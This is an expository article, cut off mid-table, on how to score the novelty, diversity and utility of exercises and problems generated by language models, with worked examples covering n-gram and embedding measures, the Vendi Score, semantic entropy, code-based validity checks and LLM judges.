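# Measuring the novelty, diversity and utility of LLM-generated problems and other creative outputs

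## What is being scored, and what novelty, diversity and utility mean

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write exercises, stories, designs and research questions in bulk. People who build on them often need to know which model or prompting method gives more creative results. Reading everything is slow and expensive, so they usually compare automated scores. An *output* is one generated item, such as an exercise or a story, and the scores measure up to three properties of outputs. *Utility* is whether an output is valid, fits the request and is usable. *Diversity* is how much the outputs differ from each other. *Novelty* is how much an output differs from what already exists. A *set* is all the outputs that a generator returns for the same prompt, and K is the number of outputs in it.

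There can be thousands of outputs to score. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2025) compared three prompts for generating beginners' Python exercises. With each prompt, a language model wrote fifty exercises for each of twenty combinations of a theme (cooking, science fiction, superheroes or board games) and a programming concept (such as loops or lists), for a total of 3,000. Three experts in programming education helped check the results by solving and rating six exercises each.

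Suppose a teacher compares fifty exercises from one generator with fifty from another. The first batch contains fifty sound versions of a single exercise. The second contains fifty quite different exercises, half of which no student could solve. Which batch is more creative depends on which property the teacher cares about. Anyone who reports a single creativity score has already chosen how much each property counts, often without saying so.

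### Novelty and utility: properties of one output

In psychology, the "standard definition" of creativity is that it requires originality and effectiveness. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set it out under that name in 2012, but researchers had worked with it, often tacitly, since the 1950s. In place of "effective", psychologists have also used "useful", "fit" and "appropriate to the task at hand", among other terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023).

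Originality alone is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters may well be new. Kant allowed for "original nonsense" in 1790. Effectiveness alone is not enough either. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, gives an example of each failure: someone who invents the wheel in the 21st century has a very useful object with no originality, and someone who builds an aeroplane out of cinder blocks has an original object that cannot fly. Under the definition, each output therefore gets two scores, novelty for originality and utility for effectiveness. Simonton treats both as matters of degree, but Nguyen and colleagues, like many who score exercises, make utility a yes-or-no judgement.

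What counts as effective depends on the kind of output. The OECD's *What makes creative ideas creative* cites a proposal to interpret the value criterion as meaningfulness and relevance in education, and as effectiveness and impact in professional work. The criteria of Nguyen and colleagues are close to the education version. A programming exercise has utility if it is valid, understandable to a student, and relevant to the theme and concept in the request.

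The OECD also reports that the two criteria tend to interact when judges rate an idea's overall creativity, and that the interaction may differ between cultures and contexts. This is a practical reason to score newness and worth separately, because a single rating, whose reliability is doubtful anyway, doesn't show how much each contributed.

Simonton wants to add a third criterion, surprise, to the standard definition. The Lorentz-Fitzgerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity both explained the null result of the Michelson-Morley experiment with equivalent equations, so he considers them equally novel and useful. But he counts Einstein's explanation as more creative because it broke with the premises of classical physics, while the other kept them. People who score language models mostly treat surprise as part of novelty. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026)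 describes novelty as whether outputs are surprising relative to conventional generation. Merging the two loses a distinction, because an exercise about doubling a recipe for quinoa porridge may be absent from every textbook and still be an obvious variation on a very old one.

Other critics, including several philosophers, hold that only an agent can produce something creative. Runco argued in 2023 that AI output lacks authenticity and intentionality even when it is original and effective, and suggested calling it "artificial creativity". This may well be right, but it does not help us choose between two generators, since the objection applies equally to both. Other philosophers drop the requirement that a creative thing be valuable. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine a torture device that fails by killing its victims too quickly, and hold that it may be creative although it is no good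 even for its purpose. Whether or not they are right, we keep utility as a criterion because a teacher has no use for an exercise that nobody can solve.

### Diversity: a property of a set

The standard definition applies to one product at a time, but a generator returns many and may repeat the same idea. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "Artificial Hivemind" effect for the tendency of language models to produce similar outputs, both within one model and across different models. Detecting this repetition requires comparing the outputs with each other, because each copy looks good on its own.

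For this reason *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of creativity tests for language models, splits the "originality" of the standard definition into novelty, which is how far a single output departs from existing or conventional ones, and diversity, which is how much the outputs vary. It cites as a precedent the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a long-established psychological test that scores "flexibility" (varied approaches) separately from "originality" (uncommon answers). Chen and colleagues make the separation look more standard than it is by crediting Runco and Jaeger with the view that creative ideas are "novel, diverse, and valuable". Runco and Jaeger's definition has only the two parts.

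Papers also differ in which outputs they count towards diversity, so two papers that report "diversity" can be measuring different quantities. Hou and colleagues define it as breadth within the space of valid answers, so invalid outputs do not add to it. Nguyen and colleagues define it over the whole set of outputs, and use *effective diversity* for the diversity when only outputs of sufficient utility count.

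Novelty is similarly ambiguous, because a thing is new only in comparison with something else. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new in all of history from ideas that are new to the person who has them. In the second sense, Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first. In scoring, the corresponding choice is the *reference corpus*, the stated collection of existing items used to measure novelty. A novelty score is close to meaningless without its corpus, because an exercise may be novel compared with what the model usually writes and quite ordinary compared with published textbooks. Chen and colleagues use the same model's ordinary responses, generated without their method. In Hou and colleagues' collection, a solution to a programming or mathematics problem is novel if it differs from the reference solutions, while one of the writing tests checks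 for word sequences that also occur in text from the training corpus.

### How the three come apart

Each of the three can be high while the other two are low. Imagine a teacher who wants fifty exercises on cooking and loops.

A generator could return the same correct, existing recipe-doubling exercise fifty times. The set would have high utility, because the exercise would work in class, but no diversity or novelty. Another generator could copy fifty exercises from fifty chapters of a published textbook, none of them about cooking or loops. The set would be diverse, but the exercises would not be new or fit the request. A third could return the same exercise fifty times, one that is unlike anything in print but impossible to solve. That set would score only on novelty.

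Cases where outputs have only some of the three properties matter more in practice. Fifty different, sound but conventional exercises have utility and diversity without novelty, which is probably fine for a teacher who needs practice material. Chen and colleagues instead consider a user who wants a single excellent and original idea, and for whom a large pool of varied but mediocre ideas is a nuisance. Hou and colleagues call the three properties "geometrically independent", meaning that a model's outputs can expand along one without moving along the others. This claim is about how the properties are defined, and only experiments can show whether real generators can raise one without lowering another.

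### The tools for comparing texts

Measuring diversity or novelty requires a number for how different two texts are. The simplest method is to count the word sequences they share. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words (or tokens, the word fragments that language models process). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has a chapter on n-grams. The sentence "Double the amount of flour" contains four 2-grams: "double the", "the amount", "amount of" and "of flour". "Multiply the flour quantity by two" contains five, and the two sentences have none in common, although they ask for the same thing. Sentences that ask for different things can also share many n-grams. "Count the eggs above the limit" and "Count the eggs below the limit" share three of their five 2-grams, but a program that is right for one is wrong for the other.

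An *embedding* is an attempt to get at meaning instead of wording. It is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a page of the company's developer documentation, its smaller model returns 1,536 numbers per text and its larger one 3,072 by default. No single number means anything readable. What matters is how close two lists are, and for this OpenAI recommends *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows starting from the same point. For lists a and b,

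cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of the arrow. *Cosine distance* is one minus this number. With lists of only two entries the arithmetic is easy to follow. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so their distance is 0. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the products add up to 24 and the lengths multiply to 25, which gives a similarity of 0.96 and a distance of 0.04. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand at right angles, and their distance is 1. OpenAI lists the measurement of diversity among the common uses of embeddings. What an embedding captures, however, is relatedness in general, and two exercises may be related because they both mention ovens.

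An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. It is the most flexible tool, since the prompt can name any property. Chen and colleagues had a judge rate quality, diversity and novelty, each from 1 to 5, and Nguyen and colleagues used one to decide whether an exercise had utility. They picked a judge from a different model family than the generator, because a model may favour its own kind of text.

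Researchers usually test whether these tools agree with people by comparing orderings, since a distance between 0 and 1 and a human rating from 1 to 5 are on different scales. A *rank correlation* measures the agreement between two orderings, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (exactly reversed). Suppose human readers rank four generators P, Q, R, S from best to worst, and an automated score ranks them P, R, Q, S. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of generators and disagree on the order of Q and R. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho is calculated from the positions in each ranking and is 0.8 for the same data, so a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.67 are not the same degree of agreement.

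### Six exercises about cooking and loops

To see how the properties differ, suppose a teacher asks a generator for exercises with the theme "cooking" and the concept "loops" (instructions that make a program repeat a step). The generator returns six. Each has the three parts that Nguyen and colleagues require: a description for the student, a reference solution, and a test suite, which is a list of inputs and correct results that a computer can use to check the student's program.

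| Exercise | What the student's program must do |
|---|---|
| A1 | Take a list of ingredient amounts and return it with every amount doubled. |
| A2 | The same task, reworded: twice as many guests are coming, and a baker needs the new amounts. |
| A3 | The same task, reworded again: a recipe for four must now serve eight. |
| B | Take an oven's temperature at each minute and count the minutes above a limit. |
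| C | Every night a ghost eats half the bowls of soup left in the pot, rounded up. Count the nights until the pot is empty. |
| D | An omelette un-cooks itself. Each minute one egg returns to an empty carton, except that every third minute one egg leaves it again. Return the number of eggs in the carton after a given time. |

A student who has solved A1 has nothing left to work out in A2 and A3, although the three look like different exercises. B is ordinary and clearly different from all three. C is odd, since textbooks seldom have ghosts in them, but it is sound. A short loop finds that ten bowls last four nights.

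D is the strangest of the six, and it is broken. By its description, two eggs have arrived and one has left after three minutes, so the carton holds one egg. The test suite accepts only three, as if an egg arrived every minute, so a student who follows the description will fail.

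## Scoring the utility of each output

Someone skimming exercise D, the omelette that un-cooks itself, would probably let it through, although its tests contradict its description. A utility score has to catch exercises like D among thousands of others, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Write down what an output must satisfy to be usable.
2. Turn each requirement into a question with a yes-or-no answer.
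3. Answer as many of the questions as possible by running code or by exact calculation, and leave only the rest to an LLM judge.
4. Report the percentage of outputs for which every answer is yes.

### Requirements as yes-or-no checks

Nguyen and Singla (2025), in *Divergent-Convergent Thinking in Large Language Models for Creative Problem Generation*, an earlier version of the paper with the 3,000 exercises, turn the three criteria for a programming exercise into exact checks. Validity requires a solvable exercise with a correct and complete test suite. Relevance requires that a student cannot solve it without the requested concept, as well as a link to the theme, and comprehensibility that the description contains enough information to solve it. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the utility of the exercise is the product:

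utility = valid × relevant × comprehensible

A single 0 makes the product 0. The utility of a set is the percentage of its outputs with a utility of 1.

Averaging would be too forgiving for this purpose. A problem that scores 9 out of 10 on eight criteria and 0 on correctness would average 8, which looks respectable even though the answer key is wrong.

The share of exercises that pass every check can be much lower than the share that pass each one. Suppose each of the three checks lets 95% of exercises through. If the checks are independent, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, pass all three. Otherwise, the share could be anything from 85%, if no exercise fails more than one check, to 95%, if the same exercises fail all three. With ten independent checks that each pass 95%, it would be about 60%. A utility percentage is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the checks used.

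Treating the criteria as independent is a fair approximation in at least one case. In *Synthesizing High-Quality Programming Tasks with LLM-based Expert and Student Agents*, Nguyen, Pădurean and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 250 Python exercises and asked two experts to judge each one. The experts accepted the test suite for 42% of the exercises, the relevance for 78% and the description for 87%. The product of these rates is 28.5%, close to the 29% of exercises that the experts rated as high quality overall.

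It helps to look at how outputs fail before writing the requirements. *CoDiQ* (2026), which presents a system for generating difficult mathematics problems, reports that most of the unsolvable problems lacked a definition or other information, or had contradictory conditions. Formatting errors were negligible, so a check that only confirms the right fields are present would catch almost none of these failures.

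### Checking validity by running code

**Running the reference solution on the tests** is the check that takes the least effort. If the solution fails, either it or the test suite is wrong, and the exercise is unusable as it stands. When Nguyen, Pădurean and colleagues kept only the exercises that passed, the share with a good test suite rose from 42% to 77%.

Nguyen and Singla also run this check, but they discard the failures and generate replacements until they have 100 exercises per request. Their utility percentages therefore cover only exercises that passed it. If a generator needed 200 attempts to fill a set of 100, and 90 of that set passed the remaining checks, its utility would be 90% of the exercises kept but 45% of all those generated. Teachers care about the first percentage, but anyone comparing generators needs both.

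The check cannot detect an error that the solution and the tests share. Suppose the reference solution for D adds an egg every minute, including every third minute. Then its results match the faulty tests, and D passes. Such errors are common when a model writes the tests after the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that models copy faults from their own code into the tests, and that tests written after faulty code were only 14% effective at detecting faults, significantly worse than tests written independently.

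Tests can also contain errors of their own. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests written by language models and found that 28% checked for behaviour the specification didn't require, the most common cause. One remedy is to have another model review the tests before they are run. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes a system that generates command-line tasks in a chain, each part from the parts before it. An independent LLM checks the tests for known defects, such as conditions that do not follow from the task, before the system runs the reference solution and the tests in a sealed container. The chain keeps the parts consistent with each other, but based on Konstantinou's finding, it also spreads one error to all of them.

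**A second model can solve the problem from its description alone.** It writes its own program, which is then run on the tests. For D, the program's results would contradict the tests, exposing the exercise as flawed. The contradiction would not show which of the two is wrong, but that doesn't matter for a utility score.

PyTaskSyn, a system by Nguyen, Pădurean and colleagues, uses two kinds of solver. GPT-4o acts as a "tutor" and is given both the exercise's description and its tests. It writes a solution, which must pass every test, and the tests must run every line of the solution. The tutor also judges the exercise's relevance. Then twenty "students", all the weaker GPT-4o-mini, try to solve the exercise from the description alone, and at least half must succeed. The table gives the experts' verdicts on the exercises that each method let through. The fifth column is the product of the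 three before it.

| Method | Tests correct | Relevant | Comprehensible | Product | High quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Reference solution passes tests | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| LLM judge gives a verdict | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| PyTaskSyn | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Asking a judge for a verdict worked barely better than running the reference solution. Having models solve the exercise worked far better, and still produced an exercise for 84% of requests within ten attempts. Both methods used models from 2024. A current judge would probably catch more, but newer solvers have improved too.

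Blind solving has two weaknesses. First, different solvers make the same mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs that fail on different tests often share an underlying fault, so they only look like independent attempts. Individual models also repeat the same faulty reasoning, which is a reason to take the second solver from another model family. Second, a sound problem may be too hard for the solver, and the check then rejects a good output.

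**Cross-checking two solutions of different kinds.** Competitive programming needs more rigour, because a contestant's program must be fast and correct on every legal input. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes such problems. A language model changes some of the conditions of an existing problem from the contest site Codeforces, then writes the new statement and two solutions. One solution is efficient, and the other is a brute-force program that is slow but so simple that it is unlikely to be wrong.

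The system also builds its own tests, using three more programs. A validator rejects inputs that break the rules of the problem. The model writes ten legal inputs and thirty that are barely illegal, then three candidate validators, and the system keeps the candidate that classifies the most inputs correctly. A generator produces the test inputs, including an exhaustive set of small cases, random and extreme cases, and cases meant to make slow programs run out of time. A checker decides whether a program's output is right, because comparing text isn't enough when a problem has several correct answers. The system chooses the checker from three candidates in the same way as the validator.

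Finally both solutions run on all the inputs. The problem survives only if they agree wherever the brute-force program finishes in time.

Zhou and colleagues evaluated the test-building part separately on 7,538 existing contest problems, using about 196,000 submitted programs. Its verdicts matched the official ones 91.1% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier method. Most of the errors were rejections of correct programs. The tests rejected 14.1% of the correct programs and accepted 3.7% of the incorrect ones.

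For new problems, the cross-check discarded 27% and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. If the 86% refers to everything the model wrote and the 94% to what was left, then out of every 100 problems the filter removed about 10 with a wrong solution and 17 with a right one, and left in about 4 with a wrong one. In some of those 4, the model may have misread its own problem statement the same way in both programs, which comparing the programs cannot reveal. The brute-force program also gives no answer on inputs too large for it.

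**Exact calculation is preferable where the subject allows it.** In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model writes integration problems together with their answers. Integrating a function is hard but differentiating the proposed answer is routine, so a computer algebra program differentiates each answer and compares the result with the original function. This avoids relying on a second model, which might share the first one's misunderstandings. Few kinds of exercise can be checked this reliably.

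### What is left for an LLM judge

Running a program can't show whether an exercise is really about cooking, so the score depends on a judge, and we need to know how closely the judge's answers match people's.

Ikram, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems*, tested this on school problems that a model had rewritten around students' interests. One rewrite changed a slice of pizza to the centre circle of a basketball court but kept the measurement of 7 inches. A realism validator, an LLM prompted to look for implausible quantities, rejected the circle. Other validators checked whether the problem was readable for the grade and whether its setting was authentic, meaning that it suits and interests middle-school students. Three people with a college-level mathematics background then answered the same pass-or-fail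 questions about 45 problems.

Ikram and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each assigned their usual number of passes and fails at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two raters.

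| Criterion | Validator matched the human majority | Kappa, validator and majority | Fleiss' kappa, the three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 30 of 45 (67%) | 0.322 | 0.310 |
| Readability | 36 of 45 (80%) | 0.281 | 0.095 |
| Authenticity | 23 of 45 (51%) | 0.133 | 0.023 |

Readability has the highest raw agreement, at 80%, but a lower kappa than realism. Ikram and colleagues attribute this to how rarely a problem failed on readability. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 72% for readability and 51% for realism, so raw agreement on readability is only 8 points above chance, out of a possible 28.

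Suppose people pass 95 of 100 exercises, and a judge passes all 100 without reading them. The two agree on 95%, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. A second judge rejects five exercises, three of which people also reject. It agrees with people on 96%, but its kappa is 0.58. Kappa is rightly low when agreement comes from passing nearly everything, but it is also very unstable when failures are this rare. If people had also rejected four of the second judge's five rejects instead of three, its kappa would have been 0.79. Ikram and colleagues left solvability out of the comparison because there were too few failures. Anyone validating a judge should include plenty of outputs that are likely to fail, and report the counts next to the kappa.

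Rare failures don't explain the result for authenticity, where chance agreement was only about 44%. The annotators disagreed with each other almost as much as random raters would, so the validator had almost no consistent human standard to match. The validator may also have been right in some cases where the annotators were wrong. For example, it rejected a baseball problem that they passed, in which a pitcher throws 7.1 innings and then 3.4, even though innings are counted in thirds. In the PyTaskSyn study, by contrast, the two experts reached a kappa of 0.8 on overall quality. They were specialists, and the protocol asked them to write a solution before judging, which probably helped. An authenticity check may need a narrower question, or answers from the students themselves.

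Some recent systems also leave correctness to the judge. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A self-evolving multi-role collaborative framework with fine-grained difficulty guidance*, generate high-school mathematics problems and have Gemini 3.0 Pro score nine qualities, including the correctness of the problem and of its solution, without executing anything. Their best version averaged 9.51 for problem correctness and 9.71 for solution correctness. These scores can rank systems, but they don't show how many problems are broken. An average of 9.5 could come from small flaws in every problem, or from nineteen perfect problems for every worthless one. Eighteen strong students who compared the system's problems with human-written ones saw little difference in correctness. This is somewhat reassuring, but each test paper had only nine problems and the system could make three attempts at each.

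If a judge must assess correctness, it should at least do so after all the other checks. For general mathematics, where Lai and colleagues can't use their exact check, they first run a fixed filter that rejects malformed problems, problems with missing or multiple final answers, and trivial copies. The judge then applies explicit rules. A judge's opinion of a problem's quality would be an even weaker basis for a utility score, since in the AutoCode study it had almost no correlation with experts' opinions.

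### Difficulty, and why broken problems look hard

Teachers and people who train models often want problems of a certain difficulty. The common measure of difficulty is the *solve rate*, the share of attempts on which a chosen model, the solver, gets the right answer. Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, generated problems that target the weaknesses of one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model solved 45% of the hardest set, compared with 77% on MATH, a standard collection. Each set had only 20 problems, so a single answer changes the rate by 5 points.

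A low solve rate can also mean that the problems are broken. Fu and colleagues used the same model to write the problems, and it wrote more flawed ones in the areas where it was weakest. Before they could interpret the 45%, they had to remove invalid and ambiguous problems and establish the correct answers by comparing those of three stronger models and checking by hand.

The confusion does damage when a system trains on problems it wrote. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another copy learns by answering them. There is no answer key, so the solver answers each question several times and its most common answer counts as correct. The question writer gets the highest reward when about half of the answers match the most common one, on the theory that such questions are moderately hard. But as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) points out, this reward measures agreement,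 not correctness. Answers also disagree when a question is missing a condition.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sampled 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five training rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check them. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed R-Zero's filter for medium difficulty were valid, so the filter was selecting for broken questions. These figures rest on a model's judgement, but a training experiment supports them. Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid ones repaired. The solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5% for the solver trained on the originals.

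Lai and colleagues solve the problem by checking validity first. Their question writer earns

reward = valid × (1 − solve rate)

where "valid" is 1 or 0 and comes from the exact check or the judge. Without the first factor, a problem that nobody can solve earns the maximum of 1. With it, the problem earns nothing. After three rounds of training on integrals, their solver got 51.0% of competition problems right on the first try. R-Zero's solver got 30.5%, scarcely better than the 28.8% of the untrained model. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the validity check may not deserve all the credit.

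A simpler precaution is to drop every problem that the solver never solves. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) gives the solver eight attempts at each problem. It labels problems with one or two successes hard and those with three to six medium, and discards those with none or eight. Dropping unsolved problems also loses some of the most useful ones, those that are valid but too hard for the solver. Zhou and colleagues found that about 4.2% of their generated problems were solvable but beyond the model that wrote them.

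A solve rate also depends on the solver, and difficulty for a language model is not the same as difficulty for a beginner. When Nguyen, Pădurean and colleagues gave exercises to ten people with programming experience, everyone solved the ones from PyTaskSyn, while the success rate on exercises written by an expert was 84%. Both kinds were about equally relevant and comprehensible. If a teacher asks for hard exercises, difficulty should be another yes-or-no requirement that specifies the solver and the range of solve rates.

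D would be the hardest of the six exercises if we judged by solve rate alone, because a competent solver would fail it every time. It gets a utility of 0 when we check validity first. The three doubling exercises, the oven exercise and the ghost's soup exercise all pass, so the set scores five out of six, or 83%. A2 and A3 count in full because their only flaw is that they are too similar to A1.

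## Scoring the diversity of a set

A diversity score should fall when outputs repeat each other, as exercises A1, A2 and A3 do. Whether it does depends on whether it compares the outputs' wording, their embeddings, or the tasks a reader recognises in them. The scores below include all six exercises, even the broken D, because whether invalid outputs should add to diversity is a separate choice.

### Comparing the wording

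The cheapest scores count n-grams. Distinct-n, which Jiwei Li and colleagues introduced in 2016 for chatbot replies, pools all the outputs in a set and computes

distinct-n = N / C

where N is the number of different n-grams and C is the total number. "Double the amount of flour" and "Multiply the flour quantity by two" have nine 2-grams between them, all different, so distinct-2 is 1.0, the maximum, although there is only one task. "Count the eggs above the limit" and "Count the eggs below the limit" have ten, seven of them different. That gives 0.7 for two tasks that need different programs.

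The ratio also falls as texts get longer, because a long text keeps reusing words like "the". Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace the problem back to the 1940s, when researchers used the same ratio to study children's speech. It matters for comparing generators because a developer can shorten the outputs with a decoding setting and so raise the score. Their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) replaces C with the number of different words one would expect in C words if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely:

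EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, 30,522 in their experiments. They tested both scores on ten dialogue systems, with crowd workers rating the diversity of groups of 15 replies. On one collection of conversations, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) with the ratings was 0.42 for the plain ratio and 0.62 for EAD. On another, it was 0.62 for the plain ratio and 0.65 for EAD. These figures are rough because they are based on only ten systems.

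EAD barely changes the scores of small sets. Six exercises of 150 words each have a C of 900, which the formula adjusts to 887, so the scores with and without the adjustment differ by 1.5%. Real text repeats itself much sooner than text in which all words are equally likely. EAD on a handful of exercises will not make two generators comparable if their exercises have very different lengths.

Other wording scores compare outputs with each other instead of pooling them. The n-gram distance between two outputs is

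distance = 1 − (n-grams in both) / (n-grams in either)

which is 1 for the flour sentences and 1 − 3/7, or 0.57, for the egg sentences. Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score of n-gram overlap that researchers devised for comparing machine translations with human ones:

Self-BLEU = (1/K) × the sum over all outputs of BLEU(output, the other outputs)

A high Self-BLEU means repetition, so papers often report 1 − Self-BLEU as diversity.

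### Averaging distances between embeddings

With embeddings, the simplest score is the average cosine distance over all pairs of outputs. A set of K outputs has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so

mean pairwise distance = (sum of the distances of all pairs) / (K(K − 1)/2)

Suppose an ideal embedding model gave A1, A2 and A3 identical embeddings and gave every other pair of exercises embeddings at right angles to each other. Of the 15 pairs, the three among the A's would have a distance of 0 and the other twelve a distance of 1. The mean distance would be 12/15, or 0.80.

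Readers can't easily tell from a score of 0.80 that the set holds four different exercises. The score also becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. In a large set split evenly into unrelated kinds, the mean distance is about 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling of the number of kinds adds half as much as the one before.

Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that mean pairwise distance also ignores how the differences between outputs combine. Suppose exercises vary in setting (an oven or a soup pot) and task (counting or doubling). Two exercises have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. One generator returns two oven-and-counting exercises and two soup-and-doubling exercises. Another returns each of the four combinations once. The mean pairwise distance (one minus similarity) is 0.67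 for both sets, although the first contains two different exercises and the second contains four.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng took their measure of diversity from ecology. Ecologists describe a habitat's diversity by its effective number of species, which is the exponential of the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is each species' share of the population. Four equally common species have an entropy of ln 4, so their effective number is 4. If one of the four makes up nearly the whole population, the effective number is close to 1.

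Generated texts don't come sorted into species. The Vendi Score gets by with the similarities between them:

1. Write the similarity of every output to every other in a K × K table, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by K.
3. Compute the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K of this matrix. They measure how much of the set lies along each of K independent directions.
4. Take the exponential of their entropy:

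Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

with 0 ln 0 counting as 0. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and none is negative, provided the similarity function meets a technical condition (positive semidefiniteness) that cosine similarity satisfies. They can therefore stand in for the species' shares.

In the running example, the three A's give one eigenvalue of 3/6. B, C and D give 1/6 each, and the remaining two eigenvalues are 0. The entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 3 × (1/6) × 1.792 = 1.24, and its exponential is 3.46. This is less than 4 because one exercise makes up half of the set. The two sets of oven and soup exercises, which have the same mean distance, score 2.00 and 2.83.

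Users can choose how much repetition lowers the score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting q, called the order, which changes the formula to (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)). The original score is the limit as q approaches 1. An order of 0.5 gives rare outputs more weight, and the running example scores 3.73. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, and the running example scores 2.00. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

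### Counting the kinds

A more direct method is to have people or an LLM judge sort the outputs into clusters of "the same exercise", then count the clusters. This requires no similarity numbers. The running example has four clusters. But the count ignores how evenly the outputs are spread across clusters, so a set of fifty with 47 copies of one exercise and one copy each of three others also has four.

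*Semantic entropy* takes the spread into account. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for detecting when a model is making up an answer, since a model that doesn't know tends to give answers with many different meanings. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, use it for the opposite purpose. If a task has many good answers, they argue, the spread reflects breadth and not error. They sample ten outputs and go through them in order. An output joins an existing cluster if the two texts entail each other, meaning that each implies the other, and otherwise starts a new one. Then

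semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability that the model gives to the outputs in cluster c.

If the six exercises were equally probable, the clusters would have probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The semantic entropy would be 1.24, and its exponential would be 3.46, the same as the Vendi Score. The two are equal because the eigenvalues equal the cluster shares whenever every similarity is either 0 or 1.

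| Set of six exercises | Clusters | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Semantic entropy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six copies of A1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A1, A2, A3, B, C, D | 4 | 0.80 | 3.46 | 1.24 |
| Six unrelated exercises | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.79 |

Weighting by probability works poorly for long outputs because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Twenty extra tokens with a probability of 0.8 each reduce a text's weight by a factor of about 87. Tan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by scoring single steps of a solution. For whole exercises, the share of outputs in each cluster is a safer weight, and it doesn't require the model's probabilities.

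They tested the scores against human judgment on 50 problems about improvising with everyday objects. For each problem, three annotators compared three models in pairs and chose the model in each pair with the broader ideas. Agreement with the majority choice (kappa) was 0.56 for semantic entropy, 0.49 for cosine similarity, and 0.34 to 0.37 for the wording scores (Self-BLEU, distinct-1 and distinct-2). The gap between semantic entropy and cosine similarity is small for 50 problems.

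### What else changes the score

The Vendi Score depends on the embedding model, so it cannot be read as a count of different exercises. No real embedding model gives two cooking exercises a similarity of zero. Suppose a generator returns fifty exercises and every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is (1 + 49 × 0.5)/50 = 0.51, the other 49 are 0.01 each, and the Vendi Score is about 13.5. If a second embedding model gives every pair a similarity of 0.8, the largest eigenvalue becomes 0.804, the others become 0.004 each, and the score for the same exercises drops to about 3.5.

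*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) takes the sensible precaution of comparing generators under a single embedding model and computing the score for each prompt before averaging. Changing the embedding model seems to affect rankings less than it affects the scores themselves. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputed its Vendi Scores with five embedding models and reached the same main conclusions about which methods did better. Chen and colleagues ranked 60 combinations of model, task and generation method by average mean pairwise distance, and the rankings from three embedding models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with each other.

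**The size of the set.** The mean pairwise distance has the same expected value for ten outputs as for a hundred. The Vendi Score does not. With every pairwise similarity fixed at 0.5:

| K | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Vendi Score / K |
|---|---|---|---|
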